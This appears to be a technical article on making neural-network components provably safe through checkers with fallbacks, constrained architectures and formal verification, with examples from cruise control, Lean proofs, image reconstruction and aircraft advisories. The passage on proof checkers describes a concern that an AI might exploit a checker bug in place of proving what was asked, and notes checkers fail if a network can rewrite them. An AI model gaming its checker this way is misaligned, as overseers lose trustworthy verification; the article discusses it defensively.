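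In one experiment, a learned method was used to recover lists of 500 numbers, most of them zero, from 250 noisy measurements. About 10% of the entries were nonzero in the training lists, compared with about 20% in the test lists, which also had larger values. On the test lists, the method diverged without the checker but converged with it, and the fallback acted only at steps 2, 7 and 12. On a different problem, the fallback never acted, even on data unlike the training examples.

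The fallback also helps when a network is merely slow. *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (2022) reports that learned optimizers often lead at first and then stall, while classical ones keep improving and frequently overtake them. A guard can switch to the classical method when the learned one stalls.

The scope of the guarantee depends on what the checker measures and what the fallback does. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) applies this pattern to training. After each proposed change to a network's parameters, a program measures the loss on 16 fixed examples. If this loss exceeds a running average by more than a tolerance ε, the program restores the last accepted parameters and the optimizer's internal state. An accepted update therefore cannot leave the measured loss more than ε above the average, whatever the optimizer does.

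This guarantee covers only 16 examples, and the average can rise. If each new measurement has a weight of 0.1 in the average and ε is 0.5, the average can rise by 0.05 at every step, or by 5 over 100 steps, without any update being rejected. The fallback also makes no progress of its own, so if the program rejects every update, the network stays untrained, whereas Heaton and colleagues' optimizer would still reach a solution by classical steps.

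### Proof checkers

In mathematics, an AI can propose a proof and a program can check it. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel rejects a proof, the fallback is to leave the theorem unproved, which is always possible and never has to happen by a deadline.

The largest test of this arrangement so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean. No one could have read it all in a day, but *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the day after its release. The certification depends on whether the formal statement is the right one and whether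 the checkers are sound, not on how Claude works or how reliable it usually is.

A formal statement can easily be the wrong one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), reports that the code for around 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of the papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Lean's kernel can be right to accept such code, but a reader who doesn't compare the statements may wrongly conclude that the paper's main theorem has been checked.

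Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no extra assumption that would make the result trivial.

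The checker can also contain bugs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents have become very effective at finding them, including in Lean's kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a concern that an AI might exploit such a bug rather than write the proof it was asked for, though he had not seen an agent try this unless explicitly asked to. The concern is still relevant to any checker of a capable network's outputs, because a network that searches for outputs the checker accepts may find some that it accepts wrongly.

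Lean's developers responded with a kernel called con-leche and a machine-checked proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler and other software that run the kernel. They therefore translated con-leche into another programming language, Rust, as a second checker called con-ron. A bug in the supporting software would probably have to exist in both languages to let a false proof past both checkers. Both accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as did Lean's official kernel and several others. Rubinstein (2026) separately ran an independent kernel on the 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

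Lean source files can contain code that runs while the computer processes them, so a malicious file could in principle interfere with the checker. As a precaution, the communities also exported the proof as plain data and ran the checkers on that. The general argument for a checker and fallback depends on the same isolation. It holds only if the network can affect the system solely through the output it proposes, so it does not cover a network that can rewrite the checker's program or inputs.

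### What the network still determines

A checker guarantees only the property it checks. The car in the example stays safe with any network, but its comfort and speed still depend on the network's proposals. If the network always proposes full acceleration, the car accelerates until the checker rejects a proposal, brakes as hard as it can, and then accelerates again. If the checker rejects every proposal, the car only brakes. A team that deploys a guarded network should therefore measure how often the fallback acts, because a high rate means the network adds little.

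The checker may also reject acceptable outputs, since its condition is usually sufficient but not necessary. *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees* (Martin, Manchester and Furieri, 2025) describes the safeguards in learned optimizers as "possibly conservative". Its alternative adds learned corrections to a convergent method and forces the corrections to shrink over time, so the optimizer needs no checker.

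Some guarantees depend on outputs that can't be checked in time. A program can check whether a car has room to brake, but it can't check a forecast until the outcome is known. The system then has to hedge, and the ski rental problem shows how much worse this can be than knowing the outcome in advance. A skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for b units, without knowing how many days the season will last. A skier who knew the length of the season would pay the smaller of b and the number of days. One who rents for b − 1 days and buys on day b never pays more than twice that minimum, and no rule without predictions or randomness has a lower worst-case ratio.

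*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) gives the skier a learned prediction of the season's length. A skier who trusts it completely makes the best choice when it is right, but can lose an unlimited amount when it is wrong. Suppose skis cost 10 units to buy and 1 unit a day to rent. If the network predicts a short season, this skier rents every day, and if the season lasts 1,000 days, pays 1,000 units instead of 10.

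Their safer rule uses a number λ between 0 and 1. If the network predicts at least b days, the skier buys on day λb, and otherwise on day b/λ, both rounded up. The ratio of the skier's cost to the minimum is then at most 1 + λ when the prediction is right and at most 1 + 1/λ for any prediction at all:

| λ | Largest ratio if the prediction is right | Largest ratio for any prediction |
|---|---|---|
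| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

With λ = 0.5 and a price of 10, a skier who expects a long season buys on day 5 and pays 4 + 10 = 14 units. This is 1.4 times the minimum if the season is long, but 2.8 times if it ends that day. A skier who expects a short season waits until day 20 to buy. If the season lasts that long, the skier pays 29 units, 2.9 times the minimum.

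At λ = 0.5, the skier's guaranteed ratio rises from 2 to 3, but the ratio is 1.5 when the network is right. The last row of the table is the old rule, which ignores the network. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, proved that no deterministic rule can improve one of the two ratios without worsening the other. Choosing the purchase day at random does better on average: for λ = 0.5 and a high price, Kumar and colleagues' formulas give expected ratios of about 1.27 when the network is right and 2.54 in the worst case. The trade-off remains, and *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves a similar one for networks that predict a probability distribution instead of a single number.

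The skier's choice of λ depends on how often they expect the network to be right. The theorem gives the two limits but doesn't help estimate how often that will be, which requires evidence about the network. An engineer can therefore have a worst-case guarantee that holds for every network and still need good test data to decide whether the network is worth using.

### What the proof still assumes

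A guarantee that no longer depends on assumptions about the network still depends on the other assumptions, and some of them become more important. The cruise control example shows how much each one can matter.

The checker's model has to be correct. Teuber and colleagues assume that the car in front keeps a constant speed. Suppose the gap is 17.5 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s, so the checker allows the car behind to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second. If the car in front starts braking at 5 m/s² at that moment, the gap falls to about 11.6 m and the closing speed rises to 13.5 m/s. Even if the car behind then brakes fully, it only matches the braking of the car in front, so the closing speed stays the same and the cars collide less than a second later unless the car in front has already stopped. A better model would include braking by the car in front and require a larger gap.

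A monitor that compares the car's motion with the model can detect such an error, but perhaps too late. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a system can discard a bad command before it reaches the actuators, so the fallback can always recover from it, whereas a wrong assumption about the surroundings shows up only through its physical effects. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a model in which the controller has already taken an unsafe action by the time a monitor detects that the surroundings have broken an assumption.

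The checker also needs accurate inputs, or inputs whose maximum error is known. If the measured gap may be wrong by up to 0.5 m and the measured closing speed by up to 0.2 m/s, the checker has to assume the worst combination. For the same proposal at a measured 10 m/s, it must require a measured gap of about 18.4 m instead of 17.35 m. This works only if someone can justify the error limits. If a second neural network estimates the gap from camera images, the guarantee still holds whatever the network that chooses the acceleration proposes, but it now depends on the accuracy of the network that estimates the gap. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly notes that monitors relying on symbolic descriptions of a scene are valid only if those descriptions are correct. It adds that a program cannot monitor every verified property while the system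 runs.

The fallback has to work from every state that the checker accepts. If a wet road reduces the strongest braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the distance needed to stop from 11 m/s rises from 12.1 to about 15.1 m. A car that accelerated at a gap of 17.5 m would have only 12.25 m left in which to stop. The fallback may also share parts with the rest of the system, such as a power supply, so that one failure disables both. Some systems have no obvious safe action. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

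Finally, the system needs enough time to switch to the fallback. If the brakes respond 0.2 s after the command and the car keeps accelerating until then, the checker must account for an interval of 0.7 s rather than 0.5 s. The gap then shrinks by 7.49 m and the closing speed reaches 11.4 m/s, so the checker must require a gap of about 20.5 m. The interval must also include the checker's own running time. If the network doesn't produce an output in time, the system must treat the missing output as a rejection, because otherwise a slow network could prevent the fallback from acting.

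## Designing the network so that the needed property always holds

An engineer can restrict the network's architecture, its fixed arrangement of operations, so that every setting of its parameters, or weights, gives a function that satisfies ψ. Training adjusts only the weights, so ψ(N) holds before training and after every retraining. A checker, by contrast, has to run at every step and tests each output separately.

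The learned step size is a simple case. An engineer can make the network's last operation output (1 + 0.9·tanh z)/L, where z is the unrestricted number the network has computed before that step. Because tanh takes values only between −1 and 1, every output is in the required interval from 0.1/L to 1.9/L, and the surrounding program doesn't have to force it there.

Some properties concern how the outputs for different inputs relate, so a checker that examines one output at a time can't enforce them. Image reconstruction depends on a property of this kind.

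### Proximal gradient descent

A medical scanner records measurements y = Ax + noise, where x is the list of pixel values in the true image and A is a known matrix that describes the scanner. If there are fewer measurements than pixels, many different images fit y equally well. Classical methods choose among them by minimizing

F(x) = ηE(x) + R(x).

Here E(x) = ½‖Ax − y‖² measures how far Ax is from the measurements y. The regularizer R(x) is larger for less plausible images, and η > 0 sets the balance between the two terms.

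Many useful regularizers have sharp corners where no gradient exists, so algorithms handle R through its proximal operator. For an input v, this operator returns the image z that minimizes

R(z) + ½‖z − v‖².

The result is more plausible than v but still close to it. For a single pixel with R(z) = |z|, for example, the operator moves v one unit towards zero and stops if it gets there, so 3 becomes 2 and 0.5 becomes 0. Proximal gradient descent alternates between a gradient step on E and the proximal operator of R:

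x_new = prox_R(x − η∇E(x)).

The convergence proof compares two candidates for z when v = x − η∇E(x). The new point minimizes the expression above, so it scores no higher than the old point x would. Combining this with the standard descent inequality for E, whose gradient has Lipschitz constant L, gives

F(x_new) ≤ F(x) − ½(1 − ηL)‖x_new − x‖².

If η is below 1/L, F falls at every step that moves the point. An engineer can calculate L because it depends only on the known matrix A.

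### Plug-and-play methods

Like a denoiser, a proximal operator takes a corrupted image and returns a more plausible one nearby. In 2013, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues proposed replacing the proximal operator with an existing denoiser, which is the idea behind plug-and-play methods. With a trained denoiser D, the step becomes x_new = D(x − η∇E(x)).

These methods often produce excellent images, but the old proof no longer applies because its step "the new point minimizes the expression above" may fail. Fang, Buchanan and Sulam (2023) point out in *What's in a Prior?* that nothing guarantees that a general network is the proximal operator of any function. If it isn't, there may be no R, and so no F for the algorithm to reduce. A user can then only watch the successive images. Pritchard and Parhi (2026) note in *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge Even with Improperly Trained Denoisers*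 that if the images oscillate, the method may be diverging, or it may still converge later.

### Conditions on an ordinary denoiser

One way to recover a proof is to limit how abruptly the denoiser's correction can change. Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge with Properly Trained Denoisers*, assume that the residual D(x) − x has a Lipschitz constant of at most ε. They also assume that E curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. One step of the algorithm then multiplies the distance between any two images by at most

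max(|1 − ημ|, |1 − ηL|) · (1 + ε).

If this factor is below 1, the images converge to a single point. A suitable η exists if ε < 2μ/(L − μ). With L = 1 and μ = 0.1, the best η is about 1.82, which makes the first part of the factor about 0.82, so ε must be below about 0.22.

When the measurements leave some feature of the image undetermined, μ is zero and no positive ε is small enough. The theorem therefore does not cover compressed sensing, in which a scanner deliberately takes too few measurements to determine the image. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge this, but their method still works well in a compressed sensing experiment that reconstructs magnetic resonance images from 30% of the usual data.

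The condition on ε is also hard to guarantee. Ryu and colleagues use spectral normalization, which divides each layer's weights by an estimate of the layer's Lipschitz constant, the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Engineers have also applied this technique to a drone's landing controller. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants, so it is at most 1 if each layer's constant is 1. For image networks, the usual version uses a shortcut that underestimates the layers' constants. When Ryu and colleagues trained a four-layer network with it, the layers had constants of 3.01, 2.96, 2.82 and 1.31, so the bound on the network's constant was about 33 instead of 1.

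They replaced the shortcut with a more accurate calculation, which increased a larger network's training time from 4.08 to 5.17 hours. Even this calculation performs only one step of an iterative estimate each time it runs. The estimate never exceeds the true magnification, so a normalized layer can still have a Lipschitz constant slightly above 1. Pritchard and Parhi regard such methods as heuristics, because running them to convergence throughout training would take too much computation. Calculating the network's exact Lipschitz constant after training is also impractical, because the problem is NP-hard even for two layers. An upper bound would be enough for the proof, and an engineer can get one by multiplying bounds on each layer of the finished network, but the product may be far above the true constant.

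Testing can prove that a denoiser violates the condition, but not that it satisfies it. Ryu and colleagues ran their algorithm on one image and compared each point it visited with the final point, dividing the change in the residual by the distance between the two points. The largest ratio they found is a lower bound on ε. For a classical denoiser called BM3D, this bound was high enough to prove a violation.

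Regularization by denoising instead treats the removed noise, x − D(x), as the gradient of a regularizer. This requires the denoiser's Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel, to be symmetric. Output i must respond to input j exactly as output j responds to input i. Suppose a denoiser for two pixels leaves the first unchanged and replaces the second with the average of both. The second output responds to the first input, but the first output doesn't respond to the second input, so no regularizer has x − D(x) as its gradient. Pritchard and Parhi cite earlier research that found the most common denoisers also lack this symmetry. Together, the framework's assumptions also imply a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the earlier difficulty remains.

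Other proofs assume that the denoiser has the lowest possible mean squared error. Such a denoiser is a proximal operator, and Pritchard and Parhi (2025), in *Nonasymptotic Convergence Rates for Plug-and-Play Methods With MMSE Denoisers*, prove how fast the resulting algorithm converges. But a trained network only approximates this denoiser, so it may not be a proximal operator.

An architecture can also guarantee part of the property and leave the rest to training. *From the Gradient-Step Denoiser to the Proximal Denoiser* (Herfeld, Denis de Senneville and colleagues, 2025) analyses a denoiser of the form D(x) = x − ∇g(x), where g(x) = ½‖x − N(x)‖² and N is an ordinary network. The Jacobian of D is symmetric for all weights. But the proof that D is a proximal operator also assumes that ∇g has a Lipschitz constant below 1, and training only adds a small penalty when an estimate of this constant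 gets too large.

Herfeld and colleagues also describe an algorithm that works without this limit. It uses D for a gradient step on g and applies the proximal operator to E instead. Because a program can calculate g, it can evaluate the whole objective after each proposed step and shorten the step until the objective falls far enough. The proof then requires a finite Lipschitz constant to exist, but its value doesn't have to be known. This method combines a restricted architecture with the kind of checker used for safeguarded optimizers.

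### Building the denoiser as a gradient

The architecture of Fang and colleagues' learned proximal networks guarantees the whole property. The design uses Gribonval and Nikolova's theorem that a continuous function is the proximal operator of some R exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points.

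A proximal operator is the gradient of a convex function. For a single pixel, the gradient is the slope, and a convex function's slope never decreases as the input grows. A denoiser that turns 1 into 0.8 and 2 into 0.5 therefore can't be a proximal operator, although each output looks reasonable alone.

To build a suitable denoiser, Fang and colleagues start with a network P that takes an image and outputs one number. Each layer adds up the previous layer's outputs with non-negative weights, adds a sum of the original pixels with weights of any sign, and applies a convex activation function that never decreases. These operations all preserve convexity, so P is convex for every permitted setting of the weights. The denoiser is the gradient of P, which a program computes with the same method it uses for gradients in training.

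Pritchard and Parhi extend the construction to more activation functions and prove convergence. They add (α/2)‖x‖² to P, with α between 0 and 1, which makes R smooth and keeps the successive images bounded. If η is below 1/L, F never increases. With any of the usual activation functions, the images also converge to a critical point, where the gradient of F is zero.

The proof requires only the sign restrictions on the weights and a small enough η, both of which a program can check. It doesn't depend on the training data, the loss or the training algorithm. If the slot admits only learned proximal networks, the convergence guarantee holds whichever one is used. The title of Pritchard and Parhi's paper reflects this by changing "properly trained" in the 2019 title to "improperly trained".

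The guaranteed speed is modest. The descent inequality limits the sum of the squared step lengths to 2/(1 − ηL) times the total fall in F. Pritchard and Parhi use η = 0.99 with L close to 1, so if F can fall by 10, the limit is 2,000. It therefore takes 2,000 steps to guarantee that at least one has length 1 or less.

### Changes around the network

As with the car's rescaled inputs, the needed property must hold for the network together with any processing before and after it. Fang and colleagues trained a network on images of 128 × 128 pixels and applied it to larger X-ray scans by denoising overlapping windows and averaging the results. Pritchard and Parhi point out that this whole procedure is no longer a proximal operator.

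A row of three pixels shows how the property can fail. Suppose the denoiser takes two pixels and replaces both with their average, which makes it the gradient of the convex function (a + b)²/4. Applied to pixels 1 and 2 and then to pixels 2 and 3, it produces two results for the middle pixel. Averaging these gives

- first output: (x1 + x2)/2
- middle output: (x1 + 2·x2 + x3)/4
- last output: (x2 + x3)/2.

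The first output responds to x2 with strength ½, but the middle output responds to x1 with strength ¼, so the Jacobian is not symmetric and the combined function isn't the gradient of any function. This happens because the middle pixel lies in two windows and the others lie in one. If every pixel lay in the same number of windows, for instance because the windows wrapped around the edges, the combination would be the gradient of an average of convex functions and the guarantee would still hold. Pritchard and Parhi avoid the issue by training networks on full images of up to 512 × 512 pixels.

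Normalization causes a similar problem. Engineers often subtract an image's mean brightness, divide by its standard deviation, apply the network and then reverse both operations, so that the denoiser works equally well on dark and bright images. The standard deviation depends on every pixel, which adds a term to the Jacobian that is generally not symmetric. Savir, Fang and Sulam (2026), in *Learning Affine-Equivariant Proximal Operators*, build the same behaviour into the convex function instead. They remove the constant terms from its layers and square its output, so that doubling the input multiplies the output by four and doubles the gradient. They apply this function to the image minus its mean and add a separate quadratic term for the mean. The gradient of the combined function is an exact proximal operator and adjusts correctly to changes in brightness and contrast. In their tests,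 this denoiser removed noise less well than an unrestricted learned proximal network at the noise level used in training, but much better at other levels.

Some changes to a network preserve the needed property. If a denoiser smooths too strongly, users often mix its output with its input, as in (1 − λ)x + λD(x), where λ is between 0 and 1. For an arbitrary denoiser, this may destroy whatever property a proof relied on. Pritchard and Parhi prove that mixing a learned proximal network's output with its input in this way gives another learned proximal network, with a smoothed and weaker regularizer.

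### Convergence to the wrong image

A network with useless weights also satisfies the convergence theorem. Suppose α = 0.8 and all the weights are zero, so that the denoiser multiplies every pixel by 0.8. If A leaves the image unchanged and η = 0.5, the algorithm converges to the measurements at two thirds of their brightness, with all the noise still visible. This image minimizes F for the regularizer that the zero weights define.

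The architecture guarantees that some regularizer exists, but training determines which one. A network that minimizes squared error learns to output the average of the images that could have produced its input. If a pixel is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, the best output by this measure is 0.4, a value the pixel never has. The classical method is meant to choose the most probable value, 0. Fang and colleagues therefore propose a different loss, which in an idealized limit leads to the most probable image.

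Experiments also show that an algorithm can converge without producing a good image. In Pritchard and Parhi's X-ray reconstructions, image quality eventually got worse as the algorithm continued, even though the theorem guarantees that F does not rise. They did not see this with magnetic resonance images and don't know the cause. Herfeld and colleagues varied the strength of their denoisers when enlarging low-resolution images. The algorithm converged at every strength, but a denoiser that was too weak or too strong produced an image further from the true one than the starting image was. Ryu and colleagues state that their theory covers only convergence, not the quality of the recovered image.

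A hospital that adopts such a method has a proof that the algorithm will converge, but it still needs to test the method on realistic scans to judge image quality. Requiring the network to be convex may also make good images harder to produce, because networks built this way can't represent every convex function efficiently.

### Learned optimizers that always converge

If the classical problem has a known solution set and the baseline method approaches it, a restricted architecture can guarantee convergence to a correct answer. The shrinking corrections that Martin and colleagues add to a classical method work this way. Let d_t be the distance to the nearest solution after t steps, and suppose the classical method multiplies this distance by at most γ at each step, where γ is below 1. The network adds a correction of size at most Cγ^t. Then

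d_(t+1) ≤ γ·d_t + C·γ^t.

Applying this inequality repeatedly gives

d_1 ≤ γ·d_0 + C

d_2 ≤ γ²·d_0 + 2C·γ

d_t ≤ γ^t·d_0 + C·t·γ^(t−1).

Every correction contributes the same amount, C·γ^(t−1), to the last line. Later corrections are smaller, but the classical method has had fewer steps in which to shrink their effect. The exponential factor eventually outweighs t, so the distance goes to zero whatever the network computes. For γ = 0.9 and C = d_0 = 1, the limits are:

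| Steps | Classical method alone | With the worst possible corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 0.0052 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.000027 | 0.0030 |
| 150 | 0.00000014 | 0.000023 |

After 100 steps, the limit is about 112 times higher with the corrections than without them. A badly trained network could need 149 steps to reach the accuracy that the classical method guarantees after 100. An engineer who can run only nine steps gets no useful guarantee, because the distance may be four times its starting value.

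Martin and colleagues keep the corrections within their limit by passing the network's output through tanh and multiplying the result by γ^t and a polynomial in t. The polynomial allows larger early corrections without changing the exponential rate.

Martin and colleagues prove that requiring corrections to shrink excludes very few good algorithms. Any algorithm that converges at the exponential rate γ can be written exactly as the classical method plus a correction, which is the difference between the algorithm's next point and the classical method's next point. This correction shrinks fast enough if the algorithm is regular, meaning that its steps also shrink at the rate γ. The regularity condition excludes algorithms that keep jumping between different solutions.

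Control theory has a parallel result, the Youla parametrization, which describes all the controllers that stabilize a linear system. It starts from one stabilizing controller and adds a stable term. In both cases, training can vary the added term freely and the system keeps the guarantee.

The full result requires a classical method that reduces the distance at every step, and some fast methods don't do this. Suppose a method guarantees only that the distance after t steps is at most 2 × 0.9^t times the initial distance. Corrections at every step could then break convergence. Martin and colleagues allow a correction only once every N steps, where N is large enough that 2 × 0.9^N is below 1. With N = 7, the smallest such value, the guaranteed rate worsens from 0.9 to about 0.994 per step. With N = 20, it is about 0.932.

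They tested the design on systems of linear equations that are difficult for standard methods. The network learned to move uphill at first, which built up momentum and made later progress faster. They also trained a network without the shrinking factor. Its training was so unstable that they limited it to 30 steps, and the network could diverge when they ran it for longer, even on problems from the same distribution.

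### Certificates for learned step sizes

Convergence in the limit may be of little use to a controller that has time for only 20 steps. In *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025) instead calculate a worst-case bound for a fixed number of steps. Their training chooses a short list of numbers, mainly a step size and a momentum value for each step, and the optimizer uses the same list for every problem.

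A condition on the whole list of step sizes can allow choices that a condition on each step would reject. Consider quadratic functions whose curvature in every direction is between 0.1 and 1, so that L = 1. The best constant step size, about 1.82, multiplies the distance to the solution by at most 0.67 over two steps. A step size of 1.15 followed by one of 4.31 lowers that bound to 0.50. The second step size is more than twice the usual limit of 2/L and could more than triple the distance if used alone. However, the first step shrinks the error most in the directions where the second would magnify it.

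Sambharya and colleagues certify a list by searching for the function and starting point on which it performs worst. They write this search as a semidefinite program, an optimization over matrices that standard solvers can handle. For smooth convex functions, the result is a number c such that, after K steps, the objective exceeds its minimum by at most c times the squared initial distance to a solution. During training, they penalize lists whose c exceeds a chosen target, and afterwards they recalculate c for the final list.

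This certificate holds for only one trained list, so retraining requires a new calculation, whereas the guarantees for learned proximal networks and shrinking corrections hold for all permitted weights. But the calculation gives the engineer a limit for the actual number of steps, and this limit applies to every problem in the class, including problems unlike the ten that Sambharya and colleagues used for training in each experiment. A statistical guarantee would cover only problems from the training distribution and would still allow occasional bad results.

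The size of the calculation doesn't depend on the number of variables in the problem, but it grows with the number of steps. The certificate may be pessimistic, because it covers every function in the class and every starting point, while in practice the optimizer always starts from zero and is used on a narrower range of problems. The certificate does not apply to a network N(x) that computes a new step size at each point, because the calculation requires the full list of step sizes in advance.

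## Verifying the trained network against its specification

For many specifications, nobody knows an architecture that satisfies ψ for every setting of the weights. An engineer can instead train an ordinary network and then try to prove that it satisfies ψ with its trained weights. A network verifier is a program that attempts this proof.

### How a verifier works

A typical specification for a verifier has the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the first set whose output lies outside the second. For the car in a crosswind, this would be a pair of readings between −3.25 and 3.25 for which the network's output is at least 1.25 above the ideal value or at least 1.25 below it. The search usually has four steps:

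1. Write the network as a set of equations and add the negation of ψ as a further constraint.
2. Starting from the input ranges, calculate for each layer in turn an interval that is certain to contain each unit's value.
3. If the output's interval rules out the negation of ψ, stop with a proof. Otherwise split the problem into cases and repeat step 2 for each.
4. If some case contains an actual input that violates ψ, return it as a counterexample.

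Splitting works well for networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once a case fixes the sign of a unit's input, the unit is linear.

For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). We want to prove that the output is at most 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so step 2 gives an output between 0 and 2, which isn't enough. This range is too wide because the two units are never positive together. If x is at least 0, the second unit is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit is 0 and the output is again at most 1, which completes the proof. If ψ required an output of at most 0.9, the first case would contain the counterexample x = 1.

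A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Completeness takes a lot of computation, because a network with n ReLU units can have up to 2^n cases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that verification is NP-complete for the most popular architectures and properties. It also reports that verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties, such as giving the same label to all images close to a given one. Such a property covers only a tiny part of the input space, whereas a controller's ψ usually covers the whole operating range. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified over a full range by 2024 had 270 ReLU units.

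### One output, a limited time or unlimited time

Checking the network alone establishes facts about single outputs. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the example of a property that requires a collision-avoidance network to order a turn whenever another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Proving this property doesn't establish that the turn is sharp enough, or that the network won't reverse it a few seconds later.

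Closed-loop verifiers include the physics. They calculate a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. Each calculation has to overestimate a little, and the errors build up. If every step made the set 5% too wide, it would be about 130 times too wide after 100 steps. Daggitt and colleagues report that guarantees from these tools rarely extend beyond a few hundred steps, but a cruise control should be safe on a trip of any length.

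To guarantee a property for unlimited time, an engineer can combine a check of the network with a proof about the rest of the system, as in the two-part rule. This requires an invariant. If nobody has found one, a second network can sometimes learn a substitute. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training a network on sampled states to act as a certificate, for example a function whose value falls along every path until the system reaches its resting point. A solver then checks that the certificate's conditions hold for all states. This check is also hard, and according to Teuber and colleagues, it had worked for continuous-time systems only with linear, single-layer controllers.

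### Turning an old proof into a query

Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, reuses a finished safety proof for a control envelope, such as the set of safe accelerations for the cruise control. It turns the formula that a runtime checker would apply to each output into the question of whether the network's output fails that formula for any state in the invariant.

If a verifier proves that the network never chooses an action outside the envelope, the old proof already covers every run of the system with the network, so the safety guarantee transfers for unlimited time. To make this precise, Teuber and colleagues define a program that behaves exactly like the network, expressed in the same logic as the old proof. Their theorem is about the system with this program in place of the original component.

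The query can ignore states outside the invariant, because a system that starts inside it and follows the envelope never leaves it. The network may have little freedom inside the invariant. For example, with a closing speed of 10 m/s, a gap of 12 m, decisions every half second and braking of up to 5 m/s², the network must brake at at least 2.85 m/s² to pass.

Braking distances depend on the square of the speed, but ordinary verifiers accept only linear conditions. Mosaic, the second contribution of Teuber and colleagues, therefore encloses each curve between straight lines and divides the inputs into regions that an existing verifier can check. The enclosure may produce false counterexamples, so Mosaic checks each one against the original curve. A ReLU network is linear in some region around any counterexample, so an exact solver can check that whole region using only the network's few inputs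 as variables. Dividing the inputs into regions also speeds up verification. For one aircraft system, a simple rewriting of the conditions could produce up to 39 trillion queries, whereas Mosaic needed about 19,000.

For the cruise control, the tool took 47 to 300 seconds to either prove a network safe or list all its counterexamples. In another case study, a network steered an airship in changing winds. It performed very well on average, but the tool proved it unsafe in large parts of the input space because the network could not handle certain unlikely gusts. Teuber and colleagues discovered this only through verification.

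The main case study is a set of networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each has six hidden layers of 45 units and chooses among nine advisories. A proven envelope for this task already existed. Teuber and colleagues checked the networks for intruders in level flight, with separate results for each previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Time (hours) |
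|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0 | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

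In one unsafe encounter, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then advises descending at that rate instead, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The envelope's proof shows that a safe advisory existed.

The two positive results are narrow. They do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples in both cases too. The negative results are still useful because the list of unsafe regions is complete for level flight, so an engineer can retrain the network on those regions or assign them to a fallback.

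### Joining the two halves in a theorem prover

VerSAILLE's two proofs come from different programs, and people combined them on paper, so an error in copying ψ from one program to the other could go unnoticed. With Vehicle, an engineer writes ψ once, and the software translates it into a loss function for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for a theorem prover. The 2026 version supports four provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra), and Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind car safe in all of them.

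They also used Rocq for a harder case, a device that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The network receives the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Φ is the property that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, including between doses.

In their model, the concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then decays. They assume that doses are far enough apart for each to have peaked before the next. When the device gives a new dose, the drug remaining from earlier ones can then only decline, which leads to a simple ψ:

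current concentration + peak concentration from the new dose ≤ safe limit.

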